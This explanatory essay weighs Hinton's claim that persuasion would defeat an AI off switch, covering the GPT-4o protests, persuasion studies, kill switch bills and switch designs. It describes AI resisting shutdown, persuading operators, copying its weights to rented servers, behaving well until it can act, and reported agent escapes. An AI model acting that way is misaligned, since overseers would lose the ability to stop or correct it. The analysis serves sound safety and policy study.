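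Users resisted a switch-off in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of the 1,482 protest posts it examined. Other users complained that the change had disrupted their work routines. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered more than 57,000 posts and classed about 11 percent as collective action, including petitions.

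There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. The pressure came from customers, who had no access to the switch but paid the company that controlled it. Their pressure kept the model available for about six more months. As *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts, OpenAI announced early in 2026 that it would withdraw access in February, and this time the campaign failed to save the model. OpenAI was retiring a popular product, not stopping a dangerous one, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do in an emergency. It does suggest that an AI with many devoted users would have people defending it even if it never argued for itself.

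### Adults and three-year-olds

Hinton's prediction is about a superintelligence, so it depends heavily on whether persuasiveness keeps rising with capability. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by about 1.6 points more. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. Training methods mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

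Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, are more worried. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which an older model had only matched. On one immigration question, a conversation with an AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. However, the least persuasive model they tested was Grok 4, whose developer had reported about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 on a demanding test of expert knowledge. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant differences between older model families, but it had few studies to compare.

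AI systems are probably still becoming more persuasive, but more slowly than they are improving at mathematics or programming. There may be a limit to how far anyone can change a stranger's political views in 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict hard psychological limits. Such a limit wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI that worked with the same person every day.

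Today's models can't persuade people as easily as an adult can persuade a three-year-old. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, a large share but still a minority. Most attempts to talk quiz takers into a wrong answer failed.

Hinton's comparison works best for knowledge. A small child believes what adults tell him about the world because he can't check it, and operators would be in a similar position if they relied on a superintelligence to report on its own work. The comparison works less well for refusal. Adults regularly fail to talk a three-year-old into putting on his shoes, but they can then carry him to the car. An AI that has only words can't use force. An operator who has resolved to switch it off whatever it tells her doesn't need to win the argument, but she does need to know when to act, and she may have to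 rely on the AI for that information.

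## The objection that people can just unplug it

The unplugging objection is the argument that AI cannot be a grave danger because people can always switch it off. It is a better argument than it sounds. AI runs on hardware that people own, in buildings they guard. An AI without a body can't stop a technician from walking into the server room, and a circuit breaker cuts the power whatever the AI says. Companies also withdraw models in practice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o despite its users' protests.

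This objection is decisive against some versions of the claim. One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview with Hinton from two days before the Shanghai speech, has a summary about why AI "can no longer be simply switched off". In July 2025, that was false of any AI system that ran only on its developer's own computers. In Shanghai, Hinton denied that people would use the switch in time, but not that it would exist or work.

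For a switch to stop a dangerous AI, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person has the authority to stop the system, or can reach someone who does.
3. They decide to stop it.
4. The stop is complete, so no copy keeps running elsewhere.

If each of these happens nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have happened, people stop the dangerous system about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the AI is persuasive enough that people decide to stop it only 30 percent of the time instead of 90, the overall figure falls to 22 percent, even though the hardware is as reliable as before. Controlling the power supply helps make a shutdown complete, but it doesn't make people more likely to order one.

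### Copies and the hardware they need

Hinton points out that software can run again on other hardware, which is a reason to doubt that unplugging an AI would stop it completely. A trained model is made up of stored numbers called weights. Cutting the power to a data centre leaves the weights intact on its disks, and a widely used model runs in several data centres at once. To stop the model completely, its developer has to halt every running copy and make sure that nobody starts another. The developer cannot do this if it has published the weights for anyone to download.

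The usual reply is that large models need scarce and conspicuous hardware. They do, and this is a good defence against an escaped AI that needs to grow, but a weak one against a single copy that only needs to keep running. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed takes roughly a terabyte of very fast memory, which one server with eight high-end AI chips can provide. Such servers are expensive, but cloud companies rent them out, and one more customer would not stand out. Training a new model of that size, or running a hundred thousand copies of the existing one, takes a large data centre that is hard to hide.

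In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Egan reported in *Godfather of AI* that even Hinton was alarmed by the damage such agents had caused and expected smarter systems to have "more and more ability to escape control". But an agent that escapes a test environment may still be running on its developer's computers, where the developer can stop it. The developer would lose that ability if the agent also copied its own weights to somebody else's machine.

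### Dependence and rivalry

People may also fail to use a working switch even when the AI has done nothing to discourage them. Suppose an engineer sees something worrying in the AI system that runs a bank's payments. If she stops it and turns out to be wrong, she disrupts payments immediately and everyone knows she did it, whereas waiting may do no harm. A company that foresees such mistakes will probably limit who may stop the system, which makes mistaken shutdowns rarer but also leaves fewer people able to act in a real emergency.

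Huxiu reported that Hinton told an American interviewer in October 2026 that the economic interests behind AI are too strong for anyone to halt it. He was talking about the development of AI as a whole, but the same interests also affect anyone deciding whether to switch off a single profitable system.

Rivalry adds to the pressure because a company that stops its best model loses ground to competitors, and a government that orders the stop may help another country. The unplugging objection implies that "people" would act like one person protecting himself, but those who hold the switch would bear most of the losses from using it, while everyone would face the danger of leaving the AI on. International agreement could reduce this problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

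Societies sometimes stop using valuable technology. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at a cost of billions of dollars, but only after a second crash, and the United States was among the last to act. Airlines also had other aircraft to fly. A hospital or bank that relies on one AI system could shut it down much more easily if it kept an older system ready and practised switching to it.

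### Switches designed against persuasion

If persuasion is the weak point, the simplest precaution is to give the switch to operators who never converse with the AI. The AI could not persuade them directly, but they would still have to learn from somebody whether it is dangerous, and those people may talk to it every day.

An automatic trigger cuts power or access when the system crosses a set limit, for example by contacting a forbidden server. Because the trigger is a simple program, the AI cannot talk it out of acting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that his company was developing automatic shut-off systems, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). But people choose the limits and can change them. After a few expensive false alarms, an AI might easily persuade them, with some justification, that the trigger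 is too sensitive.

A better variant reverses the default, so that the system stops every week unless someone renews its permission to run. An AI trying to stay on would then have to get its operators to act, because it would shut down if they hesitated. The drawback is that operators could start renewing permission out of habit, without reading what they sign.

Several people could also hold the power to stop the system, but how much this helps depends on how many of them must agree to use it. If any one of five people can stop the system alone, the AI must persuade all five not to, whereas if all five must agree, it needs to persuade only one.

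| Chance that the AI persuades each person | Stop fails if any one can order it | Stop fails if three must agree | Stop fails if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 99% | 99.999% |

The rule for switching off an AI can matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Suppose any one of five people can switch it off, and each gives in to the AI nine times in ten. All five will give in 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so the AI still gets switched off about four times in ten. If the five must be unanimous, they fail to switch it off 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) even when each gives in only one time in ten. A company that wants a dependable switch should therefore let any one of several people use it, although committees tend to require agreement before doing anything drastic.

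That rule makes false stops more likely. If each of the five has a 2 percent chance of wrongly stopping the system in a given year, the chance of at least one false stop is nearly 10 percent. A competitor or hacker would also need to deceive only one of them to take the system down.

The assumption that the five people decide independently is a more serious problem. They probably have similar training, read the same reports and talk to one another, so an argument that convinces one is likely to convince the rest. If the AI finds an argument that convinces all five one time in twenty, the stop fails at least 5 percent of the time under any of these rules, however firm each person usually is. That is five thousand times the figure in the top row of the "any one" column. It would help to choose people with different employers and sources of information, including at least one who loses nothing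 from a shutdown.

### An AI that gives no reason to stop it

All these designs assume that someone will have a reason to use the switch. A capable AI trying to stay on might not give them one. It could do good work, pass its tests and avoid setting off any trigger until it no longer depended on its operators. This is a stronger objection to switches than the one Hinton made in Shanghai, because it applies even to operators who can't be persuaded to leave the AI on.

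An off switch is still useful while the AI behaves well to avoid being switched off. People benefit from the good behaviour and have time to look for signs that it is insincere. The danger comes when the AI judges that it can act against them without being switched off, so much depends on whether anyone can detect its intentions before then.

### The kill switch bills

The Shanghai Consensus, a joint statement Hinton signed just before his speech, called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable international red lines, and investment in AI that is safe by design. These measures would mostly take effect before anyone needed to switch an AI off, which fits his view. He could also consistently support a legal duty to keep a working switch. His prediction is about AI that is smarter than people, and the duty would also cover earlier systems.

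On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would impose such duties. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the main provisions. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

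Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives the penalty for defying an order as up to $20 million a day. FindLaw's list of grounds for an order includes ten or more deaths, more than $100 million in damage, and a finding that a system is hiding its true capabilities or evading shutdown. The last ground covers an AI that seems to give people no reason to stop it, but only if somebody discovers the concealment.

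Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in a statement published by Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and enter markets where more is at stake. He meant this as a point in the law's favor, but if he is right, the law would also make people depend on agents sooner, and that dependence makes them reluctant to switch the agents off.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took a different approach in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The News International describes the bill as giving the government that power, probably by confusing it with the House bill. Kennedy's bill would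 leave the decision with the people who have the most to lose from a shutdown. The House bill is closer to the "any one" rule because it adds a second party that can order a stop when the company won't. However, the department would probably rely on the company for much of its information.

On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad rules on it, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would add delay. Paul's worry about scope is reasonable, but a narrower definition could address it, and the House bill has thresholds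 for revenue and computing power. His example also weakens his case for waiting in part, because the more widely doctors and businesses use AI, the harder it will be to add a switch later.

The bill had poor prospects even before Paul objected. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no progress on it, on Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, or on Josh Hawley's safety bill. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulation (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). No movement has been reported since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, Kennedy will have to introduce it again.

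CNN interviewed Hinton about these proposals the same week. The Ukrainian news site ZN.UA reported on 19 September that he said a kill switch would not be an effective protection in the long run, because a superintelligence could persuade people not to use it. This was nearly the same reasoning he had given in Shanghai. The bill he was discussing was evidently the House version, since it leaves the decision to Homeland Security.

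The words "in the long run" leave open that a switch could work in the meantime. Hinton told CNN that criminals' use of AI, for instance in cyberattacks, is a separate risk. A switch is much better suited to that risk, because the company can cut off a criminal's access or suspend the model without a superintelligence arguing against it.

Hinton gave more support to requiring leading companies to let independent experts check the safety of their models, which would help people notice danger. He said the public now relies too heavily on whistleblowers. As an example, he cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said it had come to light thanks to employees. If the only people who know that a model needs to be switched off are afraid to say so, a law guaranteeing an off switch is of little use.

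### An AI that cares about people

Hinton's alternative is to build AI that would not want to harm people even if they could not stop it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he rejected the idea that companies could keep AI "submissive". Such systems would be much smarter than people, he said, and would have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead. His model was a mother and her baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as building models that want to protect people rather than accumulate power over them.

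Giving an AI maternal instincts addresses a gap in the argument about subgoals, because care for people could be the goal that outweighs staying on. But people still might not be able to switch the AI off. A baby controls its mother by crying because she cares about it, but it cannot overrule her when she is sure she knows best, and she would not give it that power. An AI with maternal instincts might likewise refuse an order to shut down if it was sure it knew best.

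Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database ImageNet helped to launch modern AI, disagreed at the same conference. She thought that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Under his proposal, people would lose some of that agency, because they would be looked after like children and would not be in charge. But her objection leaves open how people could keep their agency alongside something much smarter than they are, which is the problem that led Hinton to his proposal. They may disagree more about what is possible than about what is desirable.

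Hinton repeated the idea in August 2026. CNN (2026) reported him saying that developers have to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves" and might manage it "because we're still in control". On this view, the off switch is useful for now because it lets developers stop a model that has turned out badly and train another.

Any such care would also have to last. In an interview with the American television programme *Firing Line*, which the Chinese news site Guancha published in translation in November 2026, Hinton said that AI systems had begun to make themselves smarter, work that researchers had previously done. An AI that redesigns itself could lose its concern for people. Omohundro's work gives some reason to hope that it would try not to. He argued that an agent will usually protect its goals from change because a future version with different goals would not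 pursue the present ones, just as a mother who loves her child would not take a pill that made her indifferent to it. But the AI may not know how to preserve its goals. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI the values they intend, and an AI designing its successor may face the same problem, with small errors adding up from one version to the next.
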